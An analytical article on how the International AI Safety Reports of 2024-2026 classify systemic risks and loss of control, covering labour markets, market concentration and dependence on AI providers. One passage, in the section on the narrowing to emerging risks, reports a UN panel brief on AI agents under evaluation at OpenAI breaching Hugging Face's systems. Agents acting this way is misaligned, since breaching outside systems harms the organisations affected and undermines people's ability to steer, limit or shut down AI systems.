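# Systemic risks and loss of control in the International AI Safety Reports of 2025 and 2026

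## The reports and their three categories of risk

The International AI Safety Reports are scientific assessments of general-purpose AI, meaning AI models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The language models behind chatbots and coding assistants are examples. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the series. So far it consists of an Interim Report (May 2024), two full reports (January 2025 and February 2026) and two shorter Key Updates (October and November 2025).

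All three long reports sort risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. They class loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, as a malfunction. The systemic risks include harm to labour markets and, until 2026, also included the concentration of the AI market in a few firms. It is unclear where a slower process belongs. People might gradually lose their say over the economy, culture and government as AI takes over what they used to do, without any single system escaping control. Whether the reports treat this as a separate risk or leave it between two categories depends partly on how the categories work and partly on what the reports are for.

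### Commissioning, writing and review

Governments commissioned the reports in November 2023 at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, Fox and colleagues, 2024) followed six months later as an interim report. In the foreword, Bengio thanked the British government, which had started the process and provided staff, for agreeing that the scientists should have complete independence.

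A team of more than 30 people wrote the latest report under the Chair and two lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). Outside specialists read the early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by governments and international organisations, to senior advisers including Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Daron Acemoglu, and to reviewers from industry and civil society. The industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so developers commented on an assessment of their own systems. Neither the companies nor the governments had a veto. The panel gave only technical feedback, and the writers took up comments where they thought it appropriate.

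Thirty countries nominated panel members for both the Interim Report and the January 2025 report. For the 2026 report, 29 countries did, alongside the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl note in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The United States is missing from the 2026 panel, although its Department of Commerce supplied a member for both earlier panels.

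The reports synthesise existing evidence and recommend no policy. They offer policymakers help with an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, while governments that wait for firm evidence may leave society exposed. In 2026 Bengio and colleagues caution that their chapter on risks is not an exhaustive survey, and that including a risk does not imply that it is likely or severe, or that it calls for policy action. Nor should readers take the lack of a heading for a risk as a finding that the risk is small, which limits what one can infer about cumulative erosion from the contents page alone.

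### The publications from 2024 to 2026

Seventy-five experts contributed to the Interim Report, published in May 2024 for the AI summit in Seoul. Bengio and colleagues limited it to general-purpose AI because that type had advanced particularly fast. They wrote that large-scale labour market effects and society losing control of this AI "could emerge" as capabilities grew, and that researchers disagreed about how likely this was. They attributed much of the disagreement to different expectations about what society would do to limit the risks and whether it would work.

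The first full report, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Fox and colleagues, 2025), had 96 contributing experts and was published in January 2025, shortly before the AI Action Summit in Paris. It kept the classification, restructured the text around evidence gaps and challenges for policymakers, and added a discussion of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Writing ended on 5 December 2024. Before the report was published, OpenAI announced early test results for its model o3, which scored well above earlier models on hard tests of programming and reasoning. Bengio added a note at the front telling readers to bear these results in mind when reading the risk assessments.

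The Key Updates exist because of that sort of lag. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl argue that the field moves too quickly for a yearly report to capture. The First Key Update covers new capabilities and their implications for risk. Australia's Department of Industry dates it to 15 October in *First key update* (2025). In a statement that AAP carried in *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, Bengio called the update a bridge to the next full report.

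The Second Key Update, published on 25 November 2025, covers technical safeguards and risk management (Bengio, Busch and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025*). Twelve AI companies published frameworks in 2025 setting out how they will manage risks as their models improve, though implementation could be mixed, according to the summary in *Second key update* (2025) from Australia's Department of Industry. AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* adds that the number of companies with such frameworks had more than doubled within the year, and that the frameworks' effectiveness in practice remained uncertain.

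The second full report came out on 3 February 2026 (AAP, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, 2026), ahead of a summit in India later that month. More than 100 experts took part. Bengio and colleagues added scenarios from the OECD and forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, and drew on evidence published before December 2025. No later Key Update is known as of early October 2026. The gap is not yet unusual, since the First Key Update came nine months after the January 2025 report and only eight months have passed since February.

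### Intent, failure and scale

Malicious use is the deliberate use of an AI system to do harm, for example by cloning a voice to defraud a relative, attacking a computer network or seeking help with a biological weapon. In a malfunction, the system fails or behaves in a way nobody intended, and causes harm even though its users meant none. A chatbot that invents medical advice is one example, and the reports also classify loss of control as a malfunction. Systemic risks come from the widespread deployment of AI across society and the economy, and can cause harm even when every user is well-meaning and every system works.

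Malicious use is judged by what a person does, malfunction by what a machine does, and systemic risk by what happens to a whole society, so a single case can fit more than one category. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in the 2026 report that the categories are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. The January 2025 report's section on privacy, for example, covers both a model that accidentally leaks personal data from its training set and a criminal who deliberately uses a model to infer private facts about somebody, and it places both under systemic risks. The report also describes a hypothetical case in which hospitals and banks all rely on the same few AI systems, and a bug in one system disrupts them all at once. The bug is a malfunction, but the report classes the danger as systemic because shared dependence allows one fault to disrupt many organisations.

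Conversely, the 2026 report puts influence and manipulation under malicious use, although Bengio and colleagues say in that section that some of the harms, such as dependence on AI, occur without anyone intending them. A risk's category therefore indicates which cause the writers put first, but other causes may also contribute.

### What "systemic" means

The wording for systemic risks changed between the two full reports. In January 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that these risks went "beyond the risks directly posed by capabilities of individual models" and were "associated with" widespread deployment, giving examples that ranged from labour markets to privacy and the environment. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues briefly define them in a footnote as risks that result from widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI across society and the economy. The new definition drops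 the contrast with individual models and makes deployment the cause of the risks rather than something associated with them. It also requires the AI to be highly capable, which suits the 2026 report's narrower scope.

The same footnote warns that in the EU AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, "systemic risk" refers to risks from general-purpose AI models that pose "risks of large-scale harm". That definition depends on the size of the possible harm and ties the risk to a model. A model that could help somebody build a biological weapon would be an obvious candidate for systemic risk in the European sense, but the reports discuss this danger under malicious use. Job losses spread over thousands of firms are systemic in the reports, but they would be hard to trace to any one model. A reader who knows the term from European law could easily take loss of control for a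 systemic risk, though the reports have never classified it as one.

### The risk chapters side by side

The table sets out the risks that have their own section in each of the long reports, with the headings slightly shortened.

| Category | Interim Report, May 2024 | Full report, January 2025 | Full report, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Harm to individuals through fake content | Harm to individuals through fake content | AI-generated content and criminal activity |
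| Malicious use | Disinformation and manipulation of public opinion | Manipulation of public opinion | Influence and manipulation |
| Malicious use | Cyber offence | Cyber offence | Cyberattacks |
| Malicious use | Dual-use science | Biological and chemical attacks | Biological and chemical risks |
| Malfunctions | Product functionality issues | Reliability issues | Reliability challenges |
| Malfunctions | Bias and underrepresentation | Bias | No section |
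| Malfunctions | Loss of control | Loss of control | Loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Labour market risks | Labour market risks | Labour market impacts |
| Systemic risks | Global AI divide | Global AI research and development divide | No section |
| Systemic risks | Market concentration and single points of failure | Market concentration and single points of failure | No section |
| Systemic risks | Environment | Environment | No section |
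| Systemic risks | Privacy | Privacy | No section |
| Systemic risks | Copyright infringement | Copyright infringement | No section |
| Systemic risks | No section | No section | Human autonomy |

The January 2025 report changed little more than the headings of the May 2024 report. The February 2026 report reduced the number of risks from thirteen to eight, mostly by cutting systemic risks. It kept all four kinds of malicious use, removed bias from malfunctions, and removed five of the six sections on systemic risks. It also added a systemic risk section on human autonomy, by which it means a person's capacity to set goals that reflect their own values and to act on them.

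The page numbers in the contents give a rough measure of the same shift. Malicious use takes up 26 pages in both full reports, while malfunctions fall from 22 pages to 13. Systemic risks, the category where one would first look for a gradual, society-wide loss of influence, shrink the most, from 39 pages to 12. Shares are a better guide than page counts because the two reports have different layouts. Systemic risks had about 45 per cent of these pages in 2025 and a little under a quarter in 2026.

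### The narrowing to emerging risks

In his foreword to the 2026 report, Bengio writes that, after extensive consultation, the team narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", which the report defines as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. He argues that rigorous analysis is especially valuable at the frontier because uncertainty is high there, and that a narrower report complements other efforts, including the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

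The 2026 report also cites the origin of the series to justify its narrower scope. The Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued after the 2023 summit, emphasised risks at the frontier, including misuse, problems of control and cybersecurity. It also recognised broader effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy, which the 2026 report largely leaves to others. A footnote lists bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as subjects that the 2025 report covered and the new one does not. The footnote does not mention market concentration, although that section was also dropped.

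The 2026 report uses "emerging" broadly. In January 2025, Bengio and colleagues had listed several harms as already well established: scams, non-consensual intimate imagery, child sexual abuse material, biased outputs, unreliable answers and privacy violations. The 2026 report drops bias and privacy but keeps the rest. Its new section on autonomy relies partly on evidence about companion apps with tens of millions of users, so it isn't only about the frontier. The report's definition allows for this, since it says that some emerging risks are already causing documented harm. The Declaration's distinction fits the cuts better, because the report keeps misuse and control but drops fairness and privacy. However, jobs and autonomy are in neither of the Declaration's lists as the report summarises them, so those two sections seem to reflect the writers' own judgement of what belongs at the frontier.

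It is also doubtful whether the UN panel could take over the subjects that the writers dropped. The General Assembly established the panel by a resolution of 26 August 2025. Its 40 members serve three-year terms, and Bengio co-chairs it with the journalist Maria Ressa. When the Safety Report deferred to the panel in February 2026, the panel had not yet published anything. Its preliminary report came on 1 July, so for five months neither assessment covered the environment or privacy. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven domains. These include environmental implications, human rights and democracy, but also economic implications and individual autonomy, so both assessments now cover labour and autonomy. A fuller report is due in 2027, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*.

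The panel has since begun to address frontier AI as well. In September 2026, the UN Scientific Panel on AI announced its first thematic brief in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The brief examines how AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It focuses on loss of control, which the panel defines as the point when people can no longer count on being able to steer an autonomous AI system, keep it within limits or shut it down. The panel, which Bengio co-chairs, therefore has a more recent assessment of this risk than the Safety Report he chairs, which still relies on evidence from before December 2025.

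## Labour-market harm as a systemic risk

Harm to labour markets is the only systemic risk with its own section in all three long reports. The harm comes from thousands of firms making the same reasonable purchase, such as a translation tool that lets them hire fewer translators. No firm has misused AI, and the tool has worked as intended. Most adults take part in the economy mainly through their work, so if the reports count a gradual loss of human influence as a harm anywhere, one might expect them to do so here.

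### From capability to wages

In January 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI's effect on wages and employment depends on how quickly capabilities improve, how widely businesses adopt AI, and how demand for human labour changes as productivity rises. In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues keep these factors and add that institutions can influence them, for instance through incentives to build AI that creates new tasks for people instead of automating existing ones.

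How much work AI could do depends on its capabilities. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) says that earlier computers mostly took over routine tasks that a programmer could write down as rules, whereas general-purpose AI can also help with complex problems and decisions. AI agents, which carry out long sequences of steps with little supervision, could automate a whole workflow, such as handling a customer's complaint from the first email to the refund. The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) predicts gradual effects on wages if capabilities improve over several decades. If reliability and autonomy improve quickly, it says, wages could fall suddenly within a decade and many people might have to change jobs against their will.

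AI adoption has been fast but uneven. Bengio and colleagues report that the share of US workers who use general-purpose AI rose from 30 per cent in December 2024 to 46 per cent by mid-2025. More than half of working-age people in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates use it, compared with fewer than one in ten in many lower-income economies. But a firm can adopt AI without changing its headcount. In figures that Bengio and colleagues cited in January 2025, 27 per cent of firms using AI said it had replaced some of their workers' tasks. Only 5 per cent said it had changed employment, and more than half of those changes were increases.

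Whether a tool replaces people or helps them depends largely on demand for what they produce. Suppose a translator with an AI tool can do twice as much work in a day. An agency needs as many translators as before if lower prices lead customers to order twice as many translations, but fewer if customers order only slightly more. Bengio and colleagues report that productivity gains usually range from 20 to 60 per cent in controlled studies and from 15 to 30 per cent in most workplace experiments. Employment could rise or fall alongside gains of either size.

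The effect on workers also depends on which part of a job AI automates. The 2026 report draws on *Expertise* by Autor and Thompson (2025) for this point. When AI automates the expert part of a job, more people become able to do it, so employment grows and wages fall. When AI automates the part that novices can do, the remaining work demands more skill, so wages rise and employment falls. Wages and employment in an occupation can therefore move in opposite directions, and a study that measures only one will miss the effect on the other.

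The evidence on inequality, the last step in this chain, is mixed. Bengio and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that exposure to language models in the United States peaks in occupations that pay about $90,000 a year. They also cited a simulation in which AI widens the wage gap between high- and low-income occupations in advanced economies by 10 per cent within a decade. Within a given office occupation, however, AI often raised the productivity of the least experienced workers the most, which might narrow the gaps between colleagues. The gap between countries looks more likely to grow. Bengio and colleagues cited an estimate that AI could add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income countries. Firms that automate at home also have less reason to buy services abroad, and selling such services has been one way for poorer countries to develop.

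### What "exposure" means

Sixty per cent of jobs in advanced economies, and 40 per cent in emerging ones, are exposed to general-purpose AI. The 2026 report takes these figures from *Gen-AI*, which Cazzaniga and colleagues (2024) wrote for the International Monetary Fund. Bengio and colleagues explain that a job is exposed when AI systems can technically perform or complement its tasks. The term therefore covers both an accountant who takes on more clients because AI helps her draft reports and one whose firm dismisses her because the software now drafts them.

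The 60 per cent figure measures exposure to AI and is not a forecast of job losses. Under a chart in the January 2025 report, Bengio and colleagues define exposure as the potential for productivity gains, which can lead to higher wages or to automation and lower wages. The figure has no date and does not account for whether AI would do the work more cheaply than a person, which can make a large difference. *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg and colleagues, 2024) estimated that only 23 per cent of the tasks computer vision could automate would be cost-effective for businesses to automate at the time.

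The 2026 report is not quite consistent about how firm its figure for exposed jobs is. The body of its labour-market section attributes the figure to one study and calls the jobs "highly exposed", while the section's summary states it as a fact and leaves out "highly". The figure has also stayed the same since May 2024, when the Interim Report applied it to the language models of that time. Capabilities have improved a good deal since then, so the figure may now be too low.

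Few countries collect data on which occupations use AI, so most employment researchers rely on exposure as a proxy. Studies that do this count a highly exposed occupation as affected even if its employers have barely adopted AI, which makes a real effect harder to detect.

### What the employment studies found

Some of the earliest evidence came from online freelance markets, where clients hire for short jobs and can change their hiring within weeks. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2023) found that four months after the release of ChatGPT, the number of writing jobs on one such platform had fallen by 2 per cent and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2 per cent. In January 2025, Bengio and colleagues attributed these declines to ChatGPT. A count of jobs alone would have understated the loss to writers.

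*Winners and Losers of Generative AI* (Teutloff and colleagues, 2025) found that demand for freelance machine learning programming rose by 24 per cent after ChatGPT came out, while demand for skills that AI can easily replace, such as writing and translation, fell sharply. Freelance platforms are a useful early signal because they react quickly, but they are a poor guide to the size of the effect elsewhere. A client on a platform can stop posting jobs, whereas an employer who wants fewer writers has to deal with contracts and notice periods.

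The First Key Update, published in October 2025, drew on more evidence from the wider economy. It reported that workers in some fields, especially coding, had adopted AI extensively, but that overall figures for jobs and wages had changed little. Several studies had found no discernible aggregate effect on either. However, one study suggested that employment was "potentially declining" for young workers in AI-intensive roles, and others found losses in occupations where AI can automate novice tasks or replace a skill such as translation.

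The same update gives some possible reasons why the effects were so small. Even in software, the evidence on productivity was mixed. In large workplace experiments, developers with AI code completion finished 26 per cent more tasks, but in a smaller controlled study, 16 experienced developers took 19 per cent longer when they used AI on large codebases they knew well. Agents also struggled with ordinary office work. The best completed 30 per cent of 175 tasks in a simulated software firm and fewer than 40 per cent in a customer service simulation. These scores are for 2025 models and don't show what work later models can replace.

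The February 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues draws on national studies from Denmark and the United States, neither of which found a discernible relationship between AI exposure or adoption and changes in employment. The American study is *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* by Gimbel and colleagues (2025) at Yale's Budget Lab. For Denmark, the report cites *The Unequal Adoption of ChatGPT Exacerbates Existing Inequalities among Workers* by Humlum and Vestergaard (2025). That title is about who took up ChatGPT, not employment, so anyone who wants to check the Danish result may need to look beyond that reference.

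Total employment can stay flat while employment within particular groups changes. Two American studies, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) and *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum, 2025), divided the workforce by age or seniority. They found that in AI-exposed jobs, employment of younger workers had declined since the release of ChatGPT, while employment of older workers had held steady or risen. *Generative AI and Labor Market Outcomes* (Klein Teeselink, 2025) found that highly exposed firms in Britain had slowed their hiring, particularly for junior positions. Bengio and colleagues report the direction of these effects but not their size.

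Establishing that AI caused the gap between younger and older workers is harder. Bengio and colleagues warned in January 2025 that AI's effects are difficult to separate from those of other economic forces. Comparing younger and older workers in the same occupation helps, because a slump in the occupation's business should affect both. But the comparison does not rule out other causes. Employers who become cautious for any reason tend to stop hiring before they dismiss staff, which hurts people at the start of their careers most.

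If AI is responsible, the result casts doubt on one of the more hopeful arguments in the January 2025 report, that pay gaps within occupations could shrink because novices gained the most from AI. A tool that lets one novice do the work of two also lets a firm hire one novice instead of two, or give the work to a senior colleague who uses the same tool. The productivity studies covered novices who already had jobs, while the employment studies also account for people who were never hired.

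### AI that outperforms people at nearly all tasks

Economists disagree much more about AI's future effects on work than about its present ones, and most of all about the effects of AI that would outperform people at nearly all tasks. Those who expect modest effects can point to history. According to the Interim Report, more than 60 per cent of employment in 2018 was in jobs with titles that did not exist in 1940. Bengio and colleagues write that past automation often caused hardship for the workers it displaced, but that strong gains in real wages followed for many workers in the longer term. Machines made some goods cheaper and the economy grew, which increased demand for work that machines could not do.

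The opposing argument is that this depends on having enough work that machines cannot do. The 2026 report cites Korinek and Suh (2024), *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, and Susskind (2020), *A World without Work*, among others, for the view that AI which surpasses people across nearly all tasks could greatly reduce wages and employment. New kinds of jobs would not prevent this if AI could do them too. Employers have little reason to pay a person more than it costs to have AI do the same work equally well, so wages for that work would fall as computing became cheaper. Some jobs might remain because customers prefer a person, or because people want a human in charge for ethical reasons or to keep control.

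Much of the disagreement is therefore about AI rather than economics. Bengio and colleagues trace it partly to different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people, and whether new kinds of work will appear. Current wage data cannot easily settle either point. The Interim Report describes a possible path on which wages rise at first, as AI makes workers more productive, and fall later, as more people compete for the few remaining tasks. Rising wages today would not rule out that later fall.

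The reports have become less dismissive of the pessimistic view. The May 2024 interim report described scenarios with a dramatic decline in demand for labour as "relatively fringe" among economists. The January 2025 report called the claim that AI could largely eliminate the availability of work "controversial". The 2026 report uses no such label and presents the view as one side of a disagreement. None of the reports cites a survey of economists for these descriptions, so it is hard to tell whether economists' views have changed or only the reports' assessment of them.

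### Which harms the reports count

The labour sections of the two full reports differ in the harms they cover:

| Harm | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Job losses and lower wages | Yes | Yes |
| Illness and early death after job loss | Yes, with figures | No |
| Algorithmic management | Yes | No |
| Shift of income from labour to capital | Yes, with figures | Yes, in one sentence |
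| Wider gaps between countries | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of workers' bargaining power | No | No |
| Loss of political leverage | No | No |

The January 2025 section is much more specific about what losing a job does to people. Bengio and colleagues report estimates that workers lose 5 to 30 per cent of their earnings for as long as 20 years, even after finding a new job. The risk of death rises by 50 to 100 per cent in the year after displacement and by 10 to 15 per cent annually for the next 20 years. They also cite links to depression, suicide, alcohol-related disease and worse school results for the workers' children. These figures come from job losses in general, not those due to AI, but they show why a period of adjustment can be a serious harm even if wages eventually recover.

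Algorithmic management means using software to assign tasks, monitor productivity and evaluate performance. Employers in settings from warehouses to call centres already do this with narrow AI (systems built for a single purpose). It can raise productivity, but according to the January 2025 report it often harms workers' wellbeing through constant monitoring and automated decisions about workloads. Some employers also let such systems influence whom they hire and dismiss, often without testing them enough. The report describes it as uncertain whether general-purpose AI will extend the practice, but expects more detailed monitoring and greater risks to workers' autonomy if general-purpose AI gets better at combining data from many sources.

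The 2025 labour section comes closest to the subject of control when it discusses how much say workers have over their working day. Workers can lose that say while keeping their jobs and pay. The 2026 labour section leaves this topic out, as does the new section on human autonomy, where it might have gone.

Labour's share of income is the part that goes to people for their work; the rest goes to owners of capital, such as shareholders. Bengio and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that labour's share fell by about six percentage points worldwide between 1980 and 2022. They argued that AI could speed up the decline by reducing opportunities to earn a wage and raising returns on capital. Ten per cent of earners typically receive most capital income, so the gains would go to a small group. AI might also help create "superstar" firms that take a large share of all profits.

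The International AI Safety Report 2026 reduces this to a single sentence on how AI adoption may shift earnings from labour to owners of capital, such as shareholders of firms that develop or use AI. It no longer includes the figure of six percentage points or the observation that a small number of people receive most capital income.

Neither full report treats lost wages as lost bargaining power. The closest passage is in the January 2025 report, where Bengio and colleagues write that the share of AI-driven profits that workers capture will depend on market structures and labour policies. Workers' ability to bargain is presumably part of that, but the writers do not mention it or ask how AI would affect it. The omission matters because workers who become easy to replace lose both income and the threat to leave or strike, which is part of how they obtain better pay and conditions.

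Neither labour section discusses the argument that citizens lose political leverage when states need their labour less. The January 2025 report mentions the right to work in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but only as one reason why it is important to understand labour-market risks.

Both editions discuss labour's share of income as a matter of inequality, which is reasonable if the concern is how income is distributed, but this leaves out who makes decisions. The share could equally serve as a rough measure of how much an economy still depends on people's work. The labour sections therefore contain some of the evidence needed to study declining human influence, although they don't use it for that purpose.

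### Mitigations

The Interim Report lists no mitigations for labour markets and notes only that the transition could be difficult for some workers without support. Bengio and colleagues did not list them separately in January 2025 either, but they mentioned retraining, for which they found limited evidence, and suggested monitoring adoption rates, wages, new kinds of jobs and the skills that employers want. They called for policies flexible enough to adapt as AI develops but stable enough for businesses to invest and for workers to choose their training. Countries might also need to coordinate to keep the gap between rich and poor economies from widening.

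Among its mitigations, the 2026 report lists two proposals that would affect the technology directly. The first is to pace AI deployment so that workers have time to adapt. The second is to prioritise AI that creates new labour-intensive tasks alongside the ones it automates. The second is hard to put into practice because nobody can reliably tell in advance whether a given system will displace workers or help them. For example, a customer service tool that makes one firm's staff more productive may allow another firm to halve its staff.

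The other measures gather evidence about AI's effects on work. Tests of AI on real work tasks can indicate which occupations it is likely to affect first, though they may not predict changes in jobs and wages. Data collected after deployment would be more informative, but this requires linking AI use to employment records, which few countries do. More studies of retraining are now available, and their results are mixed.

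Slowing deployment would protect some workers but also reduce growth, because the applications that threaten jobs are often the same ones that raise productivity. The reports leave the decision whether to slow it to policymakers. The January 2025 report also names the sharing of economic benefits, within and between countries, as a policy challenge. Neither edition lists a measure that would change who owns AI systems or who receives the profits from them.

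## Market concentration and dependence on a few providers

Labour-market harm comes from many firms making similar purchases, and a related risk arises when they all buy from the same few sellers. The May 2024 and January 2025 reports each gave this risk its own section, covering market concentration and the connected subject of single points of failure. Market concentration is control of a market by a small number of firms. A single point of failure is a component or provider on which so many others depend that its failure spreads to all of them. The 2026 report has no such section and discusses the subject only in passages about other things.

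### Why a few firms lead

The first obstacle for a new developer is cost. In January 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that developing a leading model often took hundreds of millions of dollars, mostly for computing power, expert staff and data. Computing power requires specialised chips, cloud infrastructure and energy. Data costs money to collect, label and clean, and the owners of many valuable datasets keep them private. Large technology companies have an advantage because they already have the money and infrastructure, and their existing services supply data that a newcomer would have to buy.

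A chart in the same section shows how quickly training costs rose. Maslej and colleagues (2024) estimate that training cost $930 for the Transformer, a 2017 model whose design most leading models still use, and about $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. They put Meta's Llama 2 70B, also from 2023, at only $3.9 million. The barrier is therefore highest for firms that want to match the leaders. A firm can spend far less if it can find customers who will accept a weaker model.

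Size brings further advantages. A developer pays for training once, while each answer costs very little. If two firms each spend $200 million on a model, the one with 100 million customers needs to recover $2 from each, and the one with one million customers needs to recover $200. The bigger firm can charge less or spend the difference on its next model. Larger models also tend to perform better, so customers prefer the systems that only large firms can afford to train. Users also generate data that developers can use to improve the model, which attracts more users. Bengio and colleagues call this a network effect but do not estimate how much user data improves a model, so it is hard to say whether this effect matters as much as the cost advantage.

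Helping smaller firms grow may not reduce market concentration much. Bengio and colleagues note that successful small firms tend to become acquisition targets for dominant companies that want their technology or want to remove a competitor. Public money spent on creating a rival could end up improving the dominant company's product.

The section explains market concentration more fully than it documents it. The only market share it gives is for cloud computing, where Amazon, Microsoft and Google control 67 per cent of services. That figure covers the whole cloud market, including ordinary websites and company databases. It matters for AI because many developers rent their computing power, sometimes from a company they compete with, but it doesn't show how customers divide their spending among AI models. For AI models, Bengio and colleagues rely on what they describe as a consensus that concentration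 is high, which they say still held in 2024.

### How one flaw becomes many failures

If only a few models are good and cheap enough, organisations in finance, healthcare and cybersecurity will build their products and procedures on the same ones and be exposed to the same bugs, biases and security holes. Because these sectors also rely on each other, problems in one make it harder for the others to cope.

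Sharing an AI model makes simultaneous failures more likely, even if the model is no worse than any other. For example, three hospitals might each use an AI system that has a one in a hundred chance of failing on a given day. If the systems are independent, the chance that all three fail on the same day is one in a million. If the hospitals share one system, the chance is one in a hundred, and when it fails, patients have nowhere else to go. The average number of failures is the same either way, so a regulator who checks the hospitals one by one would find no difference between the two cases.

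Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a security flaw in a dominant model that exposes banks and government agencies to coordinated attacks. This example is hypothetical, like the others in the section, and they cite no case in which a fault in an AI model brought down several organisations at once.

The Interim Report described two scenarios that the later version left out. In one, attackers flood a widely used AI service with requests until it stops responding, and public infrastructure that relies on the service stops too. In the other, several banks use the same model and inadvertently make similar choices, which destabilises the market. The report did not explain the steps, but the model could, for example, advise each bank to sell the same bond. The advice would be sensible for any one bank, but the price would collapse if they all followed it.

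Nothing malfunctions in the banking scenario. It is the closest any version of the section comes to the pattern in labour markets, where reasonable decisions add up to a result that nobody chose. The January 2025 version is mostly about flaws that spread, so it reads more like an account of large-scale malfunctions.

How fast a flaw spreads depends on how developers distribute a model. In May 2024, Bengio and colleagues pointed out that ChatGPT had gained more than 100 million users within two months, and that each new version of such a system, with any new faults, quickly reaches most of its users. Nobody can recall a flawed open model once people have downloaded it, but many people can inspect it for faults and adapt it, and some adapted versions may not have the flaw.

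The January 2025 report added a discussion of mitigations to the Interim Report's section. Bengio and colleagues suggest technical standards, audits and reporting requirements, and warn that these are costly and complex. Such measures make a given model less likely to fail, but they don't reduce the number of organisations disrupted if it does. To keep operating through a failure, a hospital would need a second supplier or a way of working without AI for a few days, and the section discusses neither.

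According to the same section, researchers have no established method for modelling how an AI failure would spread through connected organisations. Bengio and colleagues can therefore describe the mechanism, but they can't say how likely a large failure is or how much damage it would do.

### Countries that rely on foreign AI

Whole countries can also depend on a few providers. According to the January 2025 report's section on the global research divide, developers in the United States produced 56 per cent of notable general-purpose models in 2023. Bengio and colleagues consider access to computing power the main cause of this unequal distribution of AI research and development between countries. In November 2024 a top-tier AI chip such as Nvidia's H100 typically cost $20,000 to $30,000, and a leading model needs thousands or tens of thousands of them. Ten thousand chips at $25,000 each would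 cost $250 million, excluding buildings and electricity. Some countries would first need basic investment in power grids and internet networks, which would cost a country like Nigeria billions of dollars.

Researchers in poorer countries therefore tend to adapt open-weight models from abroad. These models often work less well in languages that are scarce in the training data, and they come with copyright and privacy restrictions. According to Bengio and colleagues, these researchers also depend on partners in richer countries for computing power and access to leading publications, and many have to go abroad to advance their careers. This leaves their countries partly reliant on others to educate the people who might build an alternative model.

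AI companies depend on poorer countries in turn, because workers there label and clean much of their training data. But these workers have little leverage, because the companies can leave much more easily than the workers can. Bengio and colleagues note that data-labelling platforms move between countries in search of cheaper labour, and describe precarious contracts, erratic schedules and exposure to graphic material that can cause post-traumatic stress disorder.

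It is unclear what would narrow the divide. Large technology companies have paid for digital training in Africa, Latin America and Asia, but Bengio and colleagues found no evidence that this leads to significant new models. New data centres might stand unused for lack of skilled staff. India is a more hopeful case, as its concentration of AI talent has grown by 263 per cent since 2016. Bengio and colleagues also mention Microsoft's plan for a $1 billion initiative in Kenya that includes a data centre campus, but they doubt that adding computing power in this way will do much about the divide. A country that hosts Microsoft's data centres also remains dependent on the company.

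The Interim Report recorded a concern that systems used all over the world mainly reflect "the values, cultures and goals of large Western corporations". The corresponding section of the January 2025 report adds the point about languages but drops the one about values and goals. The two problems are separate. A developer can fix a model that is bad at Yoruba by training it on more Yoruba, but the model could still give Nigerians answers that suit a company in California.

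### Technical, economic and political dependence

So far "dependence" has meant three things. An organisation is technically dependent on a provider if it fails when the provider fails. It is economically dependent if it cannot afford to leave. Dependence is political when it gives a few firms or states power over the people who rely on them. The reports do not separate these meanings, but separating them helps because each calls for different evidence and a different remedy.

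A group of public hospitals might use one AI model, run in its developer's data centres, to summarise patient records, order tests and draft discharge letters. If the developer installed an update overnight that made the model misread certain dosages, by morning every hospital using the model, inside or outside the group, would have the same wrong figures in its records. Assessing this technical dependence would require knowing how many hospitals share the model, how often it fails and how long they could manage without it.

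If the model works perfectly but the developer doubles the price, the hospitals would still pay. They have connected the model to their records, trained thousands of staff to use it and spent two years checking that it is safe for patients, and switching would mean doing much of this again. One would assess this kind of dependence by looking at the cost of switching, the length of contracts and how prices changed after customers committed.

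In a third case, the model works, the price is fair and the hospitals could switch providers within a year. But the developer decides which treatments the model mentions first, or the developer's home government orders it to stop serving certain customers. Because switching could take a year, the hospitals may give way on some unrelated matter to keep their access. This political dependence is the hardest of the three kinds to measure, because a provider that can cut customers off may never need to do so.

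The 2026 report gives an example of that power that most people would welcome. It describes experimental malware that contacts an outside AI service while running to get new code for evading antivirus software. Such malware is easy to disrupt because the provider can suspend the attacker's account, just as it could suspend a hospital's.

The January 2025 report covers technical dependence most fully. Bengio and colleagues describe a mechanism, scenarios and mitigations and identify a gap in the evidence, but they do not estimate the risk. They cover economic dependence mainly from the competitors' side, explaining why new developers struggle to enter the market. They do not explain how hard it is for a customer to leave a provider, which a hospital relying on one would need to know.

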